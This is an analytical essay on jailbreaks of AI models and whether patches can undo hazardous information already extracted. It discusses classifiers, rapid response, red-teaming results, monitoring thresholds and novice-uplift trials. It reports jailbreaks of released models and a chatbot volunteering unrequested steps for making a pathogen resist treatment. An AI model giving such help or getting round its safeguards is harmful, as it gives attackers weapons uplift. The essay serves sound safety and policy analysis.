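# Hazardous information obtained through a single jailbreak, and what later patching cannot undo

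## Safeguards on released models and the argument from a single success

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it about science and computer code. Knowledge of pathogens that lets a model help with vaccine research could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes in its survey of defences against biological misuse. Developers therefore add safeguards meant to prevent misuse. Users and testers keep finding jailbreaks, inputs that make a model give an answer its safeguards should have blocked. When a developer learns of a jailbreak, it can issue a patch, a change to the running system that stops that jailbreak from working.

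A patch can only affect later attempts to use a jailbreak. Someone who used it before the patch still has the answer, and if they needed nothing more from the model, the patch came too late to matter in their case.

### Releasing a model that is dangerous without its safeguards

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have each published a framework that sets capability thresholds. A model crosses a threshold when its abilities could enable extreme harm if the company deployed it without further safeguards. The company may still release the model, but the release then depends on the safeguards.

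*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through what a developer would then have to show. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. The paper's imaginary developer concedes that the model without safeguards gives real uplift, meaning that it raises a person's chance of causing harm. The developer therefore has to argue that the model with safeguards poses no more risk than a less capable model would without them. Companies already release models on this basis. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of a model with strong hacking abilities, though it suspended public access within the month under pressure from the US government.

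The safeguards come in layers, one of which, refusal training, is applied to the model itself. The developer trains the model on examples of declined requests and on people's ratings of its answers until it declines harmful requests by default. The Frontier Model Forum points out that this changes the model's behavior but not its underlying capabilities, which is why a jailbreak can still access them.

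Classifiers are separate models that check the main model's inputs and outputs. In the design of Clymer and colleagues, one classifier checks each request and another checks the request and the answer together, and either can block. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic researchers Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built an output classifier that scores an answer while the main model is still producing it, so the system can cut the answer off partway. With these classifiers in place, a user has to get past several systems at once. Developers may also add identity checks and ban accounts that keep sending suspicious requests.

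Patching deals with failures of the other safeguards. The developer in the example safety case collects jailbreaks that its classifiers catch, that people post online or that outsiders submit for a reward. It adds them to the training data and updates both the assistant and the classifiers every 24 hours. Relying on this process, rather than on safeguards that never fail, is called rapid response. The exposure window, the time in which people can exploit a jailbreak, can last longer than 24 hours because it opens when somebody first uses the jailbreak, which may be before the developer learns of it.

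### Universal jailbreaks, narrow jailbreaks and success rates

A universal jailbreak bypasses a model's safeguards on most requests in a domain, while a narrow one works on a single request or a few. Sharma and colleagues concentrated on universal jailbreaks because they think only these give a non-expert what he needs from a model to become dangerous. The model must reliably give him accurate information, since he cannot check it himself. It must also help with the vast majority of his questions and give detailed, specific answers.

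They then invited 405 participants to look for a universal jailbreak in a model guarded by an early version of the classifiers, offering up to $15,000 for a method that could answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours of red-teaming (attacking a system to test it), nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. The best participant got six answers with detail similar to the unguarded model's. This is a good result against universal jailbreaks, but participants still extracted some harmful information from the guarded model. Whether six answers would help an attacker depends on which six they are and what the attacker already knows.

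*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, proposes that the US government grade a jailbreak by how broadly it works, how dangerous the released content is, how many people could obtain or reproduce the method, and whether it still works over long conversations or extended autonomous tasks. A narrow jailbreak can therefore score low for universality and high for danger.

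Developers and outside testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that get a harmful answer. In an automated test on chemical-weapons questions, Sharma and colleagues' later system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that they had kept out of its training. The model without classifiers refused 14%, so the attack success rate fell from 86% to under 5%.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) more recently compared AI systems' responses to the same harmful requests with and without an attack. Without an attack, the systems responded unsafely 1.56% of the time to requests about violent crime and 20.31% of the time to requests about sexual content. Under attack, the rates for all eleven hazard categories were between 14.78% and 22.66%. A low rate of unsafe responses to plain requests is therefore a poor guide to the rate under attack. Some failed attacks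 are also poor evidence of safety, because the system may have been unable to decode a disguised request.

All these numbers are averages over attempts, so they don't measure how many people will try or how often each of them will try again. They also tend to count an answer that disclosed everything the same as one that barely counted as a violation.

### The argument

The objection to relying on patches uses two terms. A determined actor is a person or group who intends serious harm and keeps trying after refusals. An extraction is the act of obtaining hazardous information from the model despite its safeguards.

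1. Without safeguards, the model can give serious uplift.
2. Over the course of a deployment, some determined actor will get through.
3. One success can be sufficient: it can supply all the help from the model that the harm requires.
4. What the actor obtained stays usable after a patch.
5. A patch therefore prevents only later extractions.

Proponents of the argument from a single success conclude that rapid response does not reduce the harm from information extracted before the patch. They also conclude that a low average success rate does not put an upper limit on the chance that at least one person succeeds.

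The developer grants premise 1, since without it there would be no need for strong safeguards. Premise 2 is a forecast, and the evidence for it comes mostly from professional testers. CNAS reports that in January 2026 Anthropic's defences had withstood over 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak, although testers did find narrow ones. In April the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. CNAS traces the weakness to machine learning itself, because a model learns from examples where to draw the line between harmless and harmful requests, and no line learned that way is exact. The safeguards therefore very likely have holes, but the testers' results do not show how many people who want to commit mass murder have the skill and patience to find them.

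The argument fails most easily between premises 3 and 4. Both can be true, but of different information, and the conclusion about rapid response is then unimportant. Suppose a project needs forty answers over two months, many of them about why the previous step failed. The actor finds a jailbreak and gets twelve answers before the developer patches it. Premise 3 is true because all forty answers would have been sufficient, and a jailbreak that lasted long enough would have provided them. Premise 4 is true because the twelve answers are still on his computer. But those twelve are not sufficient, so he is stuck at step thirteen.

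Anyone making the argument about a particular harm has to identify one body of information that is enough for that harm, that a person can get before the patch arrives, and that stays useful afterwards. The argument does not follow if some information is sufficient for the harm but only other information can be obtained in time and stays useful. A short set of durable facts might meet all three conditions, but weeks of live troubleshooting would not unless the jailbreak went unnoticed for that long.

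Premise 2 has to fit the same case, so "getting through" must mean achieving a sufficient extraction, which is much harder than getting one forbidden answer.

### Two versions of the conclusion

This argument has a strong version and a modest one. The strong version holds that safeguards deserve no credit because someone will get through, so the developer might as well release the model without them. The modest version credits safeguards with the harm they prevent, minus the harm from information that gets out before the patch.

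The strong version does not follow from the premises. Suppose twenty determined actors try, and the safeguards cut each one's chance of a sufficient extraction from 50% to 5%. The expected number of successes falls from ten to one. If the twenty chances are independent, the chance of at least one success falls from near certainty to about 64%. Calling the safeguards worthless requires the further premise that a single success does all the possible damage. That could be true if the first person to succeed published what he learned, or if one attack did so much harm that a second would add little. Even then, the drop to 64% has some value. With a hundred actors, the strong version is much closer to true, because the chance of at least one success stays above 99%.

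The modest version is close to how Clymer and colleagues already do their accounting. They write the risk in a given situation as

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts to cause the harm, *D* is the expected damage from a successful attempt, *p(t)* is the chance of success after spending time *t*, and *f_T(t)* describes how much time the people attempting it are willing to spend. The developer estimates the risk *R* with no model, with the unguarded model and with the guarded model. The remaining uplift is the risk with the guarded model minus the risk with no model. The risk reduction due to the safeguards is the risk with the unguarded model minus the risk with the guarded model.

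In this model, safeguards work only by delaying people. Someone who makes *Q* requests a day to the unguarded model needs *r/Q* days for *r* requests. With safeguards, he needs *r/Q + E(r)* days to reach the same chance of success, where *E(r)* is the time he spends evading them. If *E(r)* runs to months, many people give up. If he needs three answers and finds a jailbreak in an afternoon, *E(r)* is close to zero and the safeguards deserve almost no credit. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their kind of safety case is difficult to justify where a small number of requests can cause significant harm, and they leave open the problem of harms that arrive faster than a developer can respond.

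The modest version of the argument is more a demand that developers give honest estimates for this subtraction than an attack on safety cases. The demand is still substantial, because a public statement that a company patches jailbreaks within a day includes no estimate of what hazardous information gets out before the patch.

### "Lucky once" and the reply from computer security

The thought behind premise 2 appears in a well-known statement by the Provisional IRA, an armed group fighting British rule in Northern Ireland. On 12 October 1984, the group bombed the Grand Hotel in Brighton, where Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and many of her ministers were staying. Five people died and Thatcher escaped unhurt. The IRA said afterwards that "we only have to be lucky once, you have to be lucky always", in the wording of The Irish Times' *Heavily infiltrated 'Real IRA' needs to 'get lucky' only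 once*. That article is about a later group, the "Real IRA", which the newspaper thought was continuing its attacks in the expectation that one would eventually succeed.

Computer security has its own version of the saying, that defenders must be right every time and attackers only once. In *The Defender's Dilemma*, a talk for security professionals, Bianco (2022) credits it to "literally everyone in security at one time or another" and argues that it is wrong and harmful.

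The standard reply is that an intrusion has many steps, and blocking any one of them stops it. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, described seven steps, which include researching the target, delivering a malicious file, controlling a machine remotely, and finally theft or sabotage. An intruder with a new exploit still fails if he delivers it by a route that the defenders already block. Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, reversed the slogan by arguing that the defender needs to detect only one sign of the intruder to start a response. Bianco adds that quick detection forces attackers to work to replace whatever gave them away.

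Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* applies much the same reasoning to language models. Suppose a biological attack takes 100 harmful queries, and monitoring has a 5% chance of catching each one. The chance of catching the person before he finishes is still 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. The post raises the objection that if more than 200 people try, one will escape detection. On these figures, and if their chances are independent, the probability that at least one of 200 succeeds is about 70%. The post replies that a developer should shut down access or tighten monitoring well before that many have tried, for example once there are more than three open FBI investigations.

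This is a good reply when the harm takes many queries, and Redwood Research explicitly assumes hundreds or thousands of them. In a footnote, it acknowledges that one to thirty very good answers might be enough, and calls this a possible crux. If three answers are enough, the same monitor catches the person only 14% of the time.

Detection is another weak point in the comparison with network defence. Defenders who spot an intruder early can remove him before he reaches the files, but removing him after he has copied them does not get them back. Hutchins and colleagues name data theft as the typical goal of such attacks. Information extracted from a language model is like the copied files. Someone who wants to use it to build a weapon must still obtain materials and make the weapon work, and he may fail or attract attention at any step, but those steps happen outside the developer's system,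 where no patch applies.

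## What cannot be taken back once an answer has been given

Premise 4 of the argument, that what an actor obtained stays usable after a patch, is less obvious than it looks, because someone can have a copy of the model's answer and still be unable to use it. To test the premise, we need to distinguish access to the model, a record of its answer, and the ability to act on that answer. Developers can withdraw access, and people can lack the ability or lose it, so only the record is strictly irreversible.

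### Access, record and ability

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw access at any time, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to CNAS, US officials heard within days of the release that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model and had apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from the model, and Anthropic responded by cutting off all public access, though it disputed that the jailbreak was serious. The shutdown stopped the public from asking Fable 5 anything more, but it could not delete any answers the researchers had saved.

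A developer loses even this control if it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. People can then run their own copies, which the developer cannot patch.

An answer is usually a page or two of text, which anyone can easily copy. A developer can delete the conversation from its own servers, but not a screenshot, a printout or what the user remembers. Copies do get lost by accident, but nobody can confirm that they are all gone or restore the situation from before the answer.

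Using hazardous information to do harm takes skill, materials, money, somewhere to work and enough time. A person may never have had these, and he can lose them if a supplier refuses an order, a skilled partner leaves or the police arrest him. Premise 4 is therefore certain only if it means that he keeps the text. Whether he can still do harm with it depends on the information and on him.

### Information hazards

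Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Among the types it distinguishes are data hazards, which come from specific data such as the blueprint of a weapon, and idea hazards, which come from a general idea. The idea alone may be enough for a well-prepared person who can work out the details. Merely showing that something is possible can have this effect.

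An attention hazard comes from pointing out something that is already public. In Bostrom's view, a jailbroken answer can do harm even if everything in it is also in a library. There are countless ways of doing harm, so an adversary has to search for the ones most likely to work, and anyone who draws his attention to those shortens the search.

The restriction to true information matters because a language model's answers can be wrong, and a user can keep a false recipe for as long as a true one. Sharma and colleagues assumed that a non-expert cannot check a model's answers. If they are right, he has no good reason to trust the text he keeps, and he may waste months on it. The same text is more useful to an expert, who can pick out the errors.

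Bostrom did not try to estimate how common or how serious information hazards are, and he thought the best response is often to do nothing, because the information's benefits outweigh its harms. His categories are useful for describing what leaked from a model, but assessing how long the leak will matter requires a separate measure.

### How long information stays harmful

The shelf life of information is how long it stays harmful. It varies widely, even among answers a developer would block under the same policy.

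Suppose a jailbroken model reveals a flaw in a widely used program. The attacker keeps this information, but it becomes less useful as the program's maker issues a fix and users install it. Users can be slow to do so. The WannaCry ransomware spread in May 2017 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months before, because many users had not installed the update. How long a flaw stays useful to attackers therefore depends on the slowest users. Defenders can also shorten this time. An AI developer that finds the answer in its logs can warn the program's maker, and CNAS suggests that the government could help harden the systems that attackers are likely to target after a serious jailbreak.

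A recipe for a toxic chemical does not expire in this way, because chemical reactions do not change. Governments can make the recipe harder to use by restricting the ingredients, and hospitals can make it less deadly by stocking treatments. But these measures are slow, and governments would want them even if no model had leaked anything. If the recipe is correct and the person can follow it, premise 4 is true.

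A saved laboratory protocol lasts just as well, even if it needs troubleshooting. But when a step fails, the person following it needs to know why, and his saved text covers only the failures that the model happened to mention. A patch does take away his chance to go back and ask, which is a form of access. The man who got twelve of the forty answers he needed is in this position. He can still keep those twelve until he finds a trained partner or another model that will answer the remaining questions. A patch may therefore only postpone his project, and he can choose when to resume it.

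A pointer to an obscure public source can be a single line, short enough to memorise. It is a pure example of Bostrom's attention hazard. Once the user knows which document to read, they no longer need the model or the jailbreak. The document's owner could take it down, but the user has probably downloaded it by then. The pointer remains harmful until the document is no longer harmful, for instance because someone has fixed the weakness it describes.

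Bostrom described a similar difference between military technologies. A country that leads in weapons research might accept that its discoveries will leak, because it expects to stay ahead of whoever copies them. This works only while it can still develop better weapons. Some weapons may be close to the limit of what is possible, and Bostrom's example is the hydrogen bomb as a deterrent. The leader can't stay ahead by improving such a weapon, so old information about it is nearly as useful as new. Software makers can stay ahead by replacing the program that an attacker knows about, but they can't change the chemistry that an attacker has learned.

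### Whether weapons knowledge can be lost

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that it is largely wrong to regard nuclear weapons as the best example of knowledge that is here to stay, as many people do. The argument depends on a distinction between explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and so store and copy, and tacit knowledge, which they have not put into words and perhaps cannot. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, couldn't explain how they do it, and children learn by trying.

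Explicit knowledge that is widely stored will last, barring a social catastrophe. Tacit knowledge decays when people stop practising, and is lost when they die if they haven't trained successors. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if all weapons design stopped for about two generations, people would still have the diagrams but would have to reinvent the bomb instead of copying it.

MacKenzie sets out the evidence in *Knowing Machines*, which includes a version of the article. Some of it comes from Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The basic idea of the bomb was in place by early 1943, and the laboratory's first plan provided for six theoretical physicists, twelve experimentalists and a small supporting staff. Less than three years later, the technical staff was about 3,000. Much of their work was practical engineering that the physicists had badly underestimated.

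Countries that tried to copy a bomb were in a position closer to that of someone with a stolen answer. Mackenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their work, that the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design in June 1945. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave them top priority, but they still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Pakistan reportedly received a tested design from China and then spent several years getting it to work. One American official commented that having the instructions doesn't mean the first attempt will succeed.

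These histories are good evidence that a document can be far from sufficient, but they do not measure how much of the delay was due to missing skill. The Soviet Union also had to produce its own plutonium in a country devastated by war, as MacKenzie acknowledges. He and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories, and the designers insisted that written knowledge and computer models could not replace their judgment. MacKenzie accepts that they may have wanted to make a case against a ban on nuclear tests, but the minority who favored a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge either.

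This only partly helps someone who doubts premise 4. It doesn't cast doubt on the permanence of the record, since MacKenzie and Spinardi say that much of the explicit knowledge about nuclear weapons is irrevocably public. Their argument is about ability, and the loss of ability they describe takes decades, while someone who has just extracted an answer from a model may want to act within months. Only the claim that written instructions may be insufficient from the day a person gets them applies to jailbreaks.

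The Soviet Union and Pakistan did eventually build nuclear weapons. MacKenzie compares the need for tacit knowledge to friction that slows the work, and suggests that intelligence agencies might detect an attempt to rebuild nuclear weapons before it succeeded. That delay is much less valuable when nobody has noticed the person making the attempt.

MacKenzie also gives three reasons not to overstate the argument. Knowing that a task is feasible encourages people to persist and shows them where to concentrate. Relevant skill can come from elsewhere, such as the civilian nuclear industry. And a crude weapon might need much less skill than the sophisticated ones that states have built, though experts disagree about this and nobody is known to have tried. All three apply to someone with a jailbroken answer. A model may tell him that his plan is feasible, he may have learned laboratory work in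 an ordinary job, and he may be content with something crude. A model that answers follow-up questions might also supply some of the skill that a document like Fuchs's sketch can't.

Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treated the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of making disarmament permanent, along with dismantling a country's network of materials, skills and institutions. A state might agree to dismantle its own weapons complex in this way, but an AI developer has no comparable way to erase what a user has learned.

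### The H-bomb article

In 1979 the US government sued to stop The Progressive, a Wisconsin magazine, from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how the hydrogen bomb works. The magazine argued that the information was already public and that any diligent person could find it. In March the US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin barred publication of the technical parts in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979).

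Judge Warren thought that Morland's article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends in building a hydrogen bomb, even though it was not a do-it-yourself guide, since the work takes a large industry and a group of talented scientists. His example was a team of French physicists in the late 1930s who failed to take full account of an elementary point about chain reactions, an oversight that no other nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. When the magazine's side argued that other countries would get the bomb sooner or later, the judge replied that time itself can be very important. On this view, information that is insufficient on its own can still be dangerous if the person who gets it already has most of the rest.

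By June the magazine was arguing that the secret was already public. Officials had mistakenly declassified two secret reports, which were on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years before staff discovered the error and removed them. In the second *United States v. Progressive, Inc* ruling (US District Court, W.D. Wisconsin, 1979), Judge Warren kept the ban in place, writing that he could not tell whether foreign scientists or intelligence agents had obtained the vital information.

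A developer that has just patched a jailbreak is in a somewhat better position than the library because its logs may show which account received which answer, but they won't show where the answer went next.

The ban lasted until September. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* (Babcock and O'Toole, 1979) reported that the government gave up a day after another Wisconsin newspaper, the Madison Press Connection, printed a letter on the subject. The magazine published Morland's article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. MacKenzie concludes that the lawsuit backfired by drawing attention to Morland's guesses, in effect confirming some of them, and making collecting bomb information a libertarian cause. Bostrom warns more generally that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. His example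 is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Thatcher tried to ban it.

A court order delayed publication by only about six months, even though it named a specific magazine and the magazine obeyed it. Containment was hard in this case because Morland had worked the information out for himself, and others could do the same even if the court suppressed his article. The episode does not prove that secrecy was useless before 1979. Judge Warren pointed out that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb some twenty-six years after the first American explosion, although MacKenzie and Spinardi would attribute much of this to the difficulty of building one. Nobody has shown that any country built a bomb faster because of the article.

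### The bird flu papers

When officials dealt with two papers on H5N1 bird flu in 2011 and 2012, the researchers and journals were willing to wait. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each produced a form of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use in place of humans. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments.

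This would have worked only with a practical way to give the details to scientists and health officials who had a good reason to see them, and nobody found one. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favored publishing both papers in full after a delay. The advisory board reviewed revised versions in March and changed its recommendation, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June.

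Even though everyone cooperated, restricting the details to a trusted group proved too difficult. The general idea could no longer be taken back well before the journals published, because newspapers had already reported that the experiments had worked. In Bostrom's terms, the board could still do something about the data hazard but not the idea hazard.

No attack based on the papers has come to light, but that is little evidence of how dangerous the details were. Few people may want to carry out such an attack, the laboratory work may be hard, or the papers may have supplied little of what an attacker would need. The journals never published the redacted versions, so nobody knows how well those would have kept the details secret. Publication also had benefits, such as helping health officials recognise dangerous strains in nature, but there is no such benefit when a determined actor privately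 obtains an answer.

The board also had months to think before the details became public, whereas a language model's answer reaches the user within seconds. The nearest equivalent to the board's review is the moment when an output classifier checks the answer and can still cut it off.

### Passing on the method and passing on the answer

Someone who has jailbroken a model can share either the method or the information it produced. The difference matters a great deal for patching because a working patch disables the method for everyone at once, including people who have received it but haven't used it yet. If a hundred people have a method and only one has tried it, a quick patch can prevent ninety-nine extractions. The patch may not stop variants of the method, and the original may still work on another company's model. Patching still helps, most of all when a method spreads easily, which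 is one of the things the CNAS scale is meant to grade.

Later patching does not affect an answer that has already been given. Anyone who receives a copy needs no jailbreak, account or skill in getting around safeguards, so the developer can't block or ban them and probably won't know they exist.

Safeguards can be much less effective when people share the answers they obtain. In the earlier example of twenty determined actors, safeguards cut the expected number of successes from ten to one, assuming that nobody shared the answer. If anyone who succeeds shares it with all the others, a single success supplies all twenty. The chance of at least one success with safeguards was about 64%, so the expected number of people with the information is 0.64 × 20, or about 13. Without safeguards it would be almost exactly 20. The safeguards therefore reduce the number by about a third instead of nine-tenths.

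Complete sharing is an extreme assumption. Someone planning an attack has good reason to keep quiet, because every recipient might report him. By contrast, the campaigners and journalists who spread the H-bomb information in 1979 wanted a public debate. A person who wants as much damage as possible, and doesn't mind who causes it, might be more willing to share, as they were.

Readers may also distrust extracted information. In his June ruling, Judge Warren quoted an earlier court's observation that readers treat reports from uncertain sources as unreliable, but would not dismiss the same report from an official in a position to know. An anonymous recipe on a forum may be genuine, a hoax or a model's mistake, and a reader without expertise can't easily tell which. This doubt slows the useful spread of extracted information even when it is easy to copy. A developer could remove the doubt by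 announcing exactly what leaked, much as the government's lawsuit lent authority to Morland's guesses. CNAS recommends that a standing government process decide how to disclose a jailbreak with the least risk to security, and the same caution should apply to disclosing the answers it produced.

People who look for jailbreaks as a hobby or for a reward have a reason to reveal their methods, since that is how they get credit or payment. The developer can then patch those methods. A determined actor has no reason to reveal his method or the answer he got before he acts, so the developer may patch the method without learning that he used it.

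## How much a single extraction gives

According to premise 3, one success can give someone all the help they need from the model to cause a particular harm. One success could mean getting a single answer out of a guarded model, or finding a universal jailbreak and questioning the model for a month. The premise is much more plausible in the second case.

### Counting answered requests

Let *K* be the number of answered requests it takes someone to get the information they need to cause a particular harm. *K* depends on the harm and on what the person already knows. A trained microbiologist doesn't need most of the explanations a beginner would, and *K* is zero for someone who already knows enough.

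A single answer is enough only if *K* is 1. A conversation can produce dozens of answers, and the later ones are often the most useful because the user can ask about whatever he didn't understand. If a jailbreak works on only one topic, using it a hundred times gives roughly a hundred versions of the same answer, which helps only if the user's other questions are about that topic too. A universal jailbreak can reach any *K* if it lasts long enough, which at *q* answers a day means *K/q* days.

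An attacker can't always choose how many questions he asks per day. He can write some in advance and ask them all in an afternoon, but others come up only when an experiment fails. Suppose he needs answers to 300 questions. If he can write them all in advance, a jailbreak that lasts a day may be enough. If fifty of them depend on experiments, and he can run only one experiment a day, the jailbreak has to last at least fifty days, however quickly the model answers.

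Redwood Research assumes that bioterrorism takes hundreds or thousands of queries because it pictures the attackers as a small team without top expertise who get stuck while making the weapon and need the equivalent of many hours of advice. Redwood Research acknowledges in the 2024 post that this may be wrong, because the post's main author is not a biosecurity expert and the number depends on which steps are hard. The footnote about one to thirty very good answers describes attackers who instead need, for example, a really good general idea or a pointer to the best source online. Redwood Research doubts that this would help much with bioterrorism. The disagreement about *K* is therefore largely about whether attackers lack ideas or the ability to carry them out.

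An account by David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, somewhat supports the lower number. An AI company that he did not name had hired him to test a chatbot before its release. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that the chatbot described how to make a known pathogen resist treatment, pointed out a weakness in a major transit system, and added steps he had not requested. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," Relman told the New York Times. Such unrequested help could lower *K* for a beginner, who often doesn't know what to ask.

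Alex Sanderford, who leads safety policy and enforcement at Anthropic, said of such tests that producing plausible-sounding text is very different from giving someone what they would need to act, according to the technology news site Futurism. OpenAI denied that this kind of testing shows a meaningful increase in anyone's ability to do harm. Relman kept the pathogen and the company secret to avoid inspiring anyone, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from checking his account. Nobody followed the chatbot's advice, either. His experience is good evidence that a chatbot can volunteer a plan that alarms an expert, but it doesn't show how many more answers a person would need to carry the plan out.

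### Biological, chemical and cyber misuse

A contagious pathogen multiplies by itself, so a single successful project could cause enormous harm. Redwood Research therefore considers even hundreds of biology queries unacceptable. It treats cybercrime differently because thousands or tens of thousands of people already hack for a living, so a model that isn't far better than they are adds to the damage mainly by making their work cheaper. Redwood suggests that a developer might keep the damage under $100 million by limiting cybercrime queries to 100,000. That is about $1,000 of damage per query, so one extra answer makes little difference.

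This estimate fits recent models less well. In April 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Anthropic limited access to Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, until it could resolve the risks. If a model can find serious flaws that human hackers have missed, it does more than make their work cheaper, and one answer about an unknown flaw in a popular program may be worth thousands of routine ones. Counting requests can also mislead when a model works for hours after a single instruction. *K* might be 1 even though the same work would take a skilled person weeks.

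Chemical weapons probably fall in between. A correct recipe might be most of what a trained chemist needs from a model, so *K* could be small for him. But a chemical agent doesn't multiply, so an attacker has to make and release enough to harm everyone he targets. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed with biological weapons but killed people on the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin in 1995. It had trained chemists and a lot of money, so we can't infer much from its success about what a beginner could do with a recipe.

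Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report a survey of more than 100 national security experts. Seventy per cent believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. Their main concern was biology that could cause a pandemic, not chemical attacks. The experts were ranking their fears about AI, so the survey doesn't show that a chemical attack would require more answers from an AI model.

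### Eight weeks with unblocked models

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a group that measures AI capabilities. Such scores suggest that a beginner with a jailbreak would get expert-level advice. The best available test of whether beginners could use that advice is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

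Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks they had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They attempted five tasks that together model how scientists produce a virus from a known genetic sequence, but the virus they used was harmless. The staff gave them goals but no instructions, and they chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Seventy-six participants could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

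These models ran without safety classifiers, so the group with access to them was in much the same position as someone with a universal jailbreak that nobody patches for eight weeks.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 (6.6%) who had only the internet. For those five, *K* was zero, because they succeeded without any answers from a model. The people with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or nearly 900 over the 39 sessions. That total is within Redwood Research's range of hundreds to thousands, but it isn't an estimate of *K*, because almost everyone with that much help still failed.

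The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the task of keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

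They then combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could be anything from a somewhat lower chance of success to one more than twice as high. The same analysis gives a ratio of only 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, so the 1.42 cannot be multiplied by itself for each task.

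The trial was also too small for such difficult tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that 18.8% of participants would complete the core tasks without models and 40.4% with them. At the success rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reasonably concludes that the result gives some confidence that there was no large effect. But the trial could easily have missed a doubling, which would matter a great deal if many people were trying to cause a catastrophe.

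The success rate also does not carry over directly to a real attack. The participants were given a laboratory and materials, and they practised the stages separately instead of completing one continuous project. A real attack would be harder in both respects. But the participants could not study or use the models outside their sessions, and they had to stop after eight weeks, while a determined actor could work for a year.

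### Why the beginners failed

The success rate may be low because beginners lack tacit knowledge, in which case better answers may not help them much. But if they fail because the answers are wrong, a more accurate model could make the same jailbreak far more dangerous.

The RAND Corporation, an American think tank, argued in 2025 that models can convey much of the skill that people regard as tacit. It concluded that models released in 2024 could contribute meaningfully to biological weapons development by guiding people without training, Futurism reports. In December 2025, two RAND scientists showed that commercially available models could help with the hardest stage of assembling a virus's genetic material, according to Hindustan Times. Neither finding established that an untrained person would succeed in the lab, and the Active Site trial suggested that most would not.

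Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the participants' notebooks and conversations for a task that required choosing pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a suitable method for joining them. This choice takes no hands-on skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the group with models as having requested the right pieces, but only 12 of them completed the task. The other 44 appeared to have failed at the hands-on lab work.

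The notebooks showed that many participants had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. By their final attempts, only 29 people were using pieces and a method that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 participants but 41% of those 29. This is strong evidence that bad advice stopped many people before their laboratory skill was tested. Better advice might not have given everyone a 41% chance, though, because the 29 who chose correctly may have been more capable.

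Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and respond better to badly written prompts. The reanalysis came from RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, both of which had already argued that inexperience is a weaker barrier than many people think. But its main finding is based on counts of what participants wrote down, and is a good reason not to apply the trial's results to current models. Active Site planned a follow-up trial for later in 2026.

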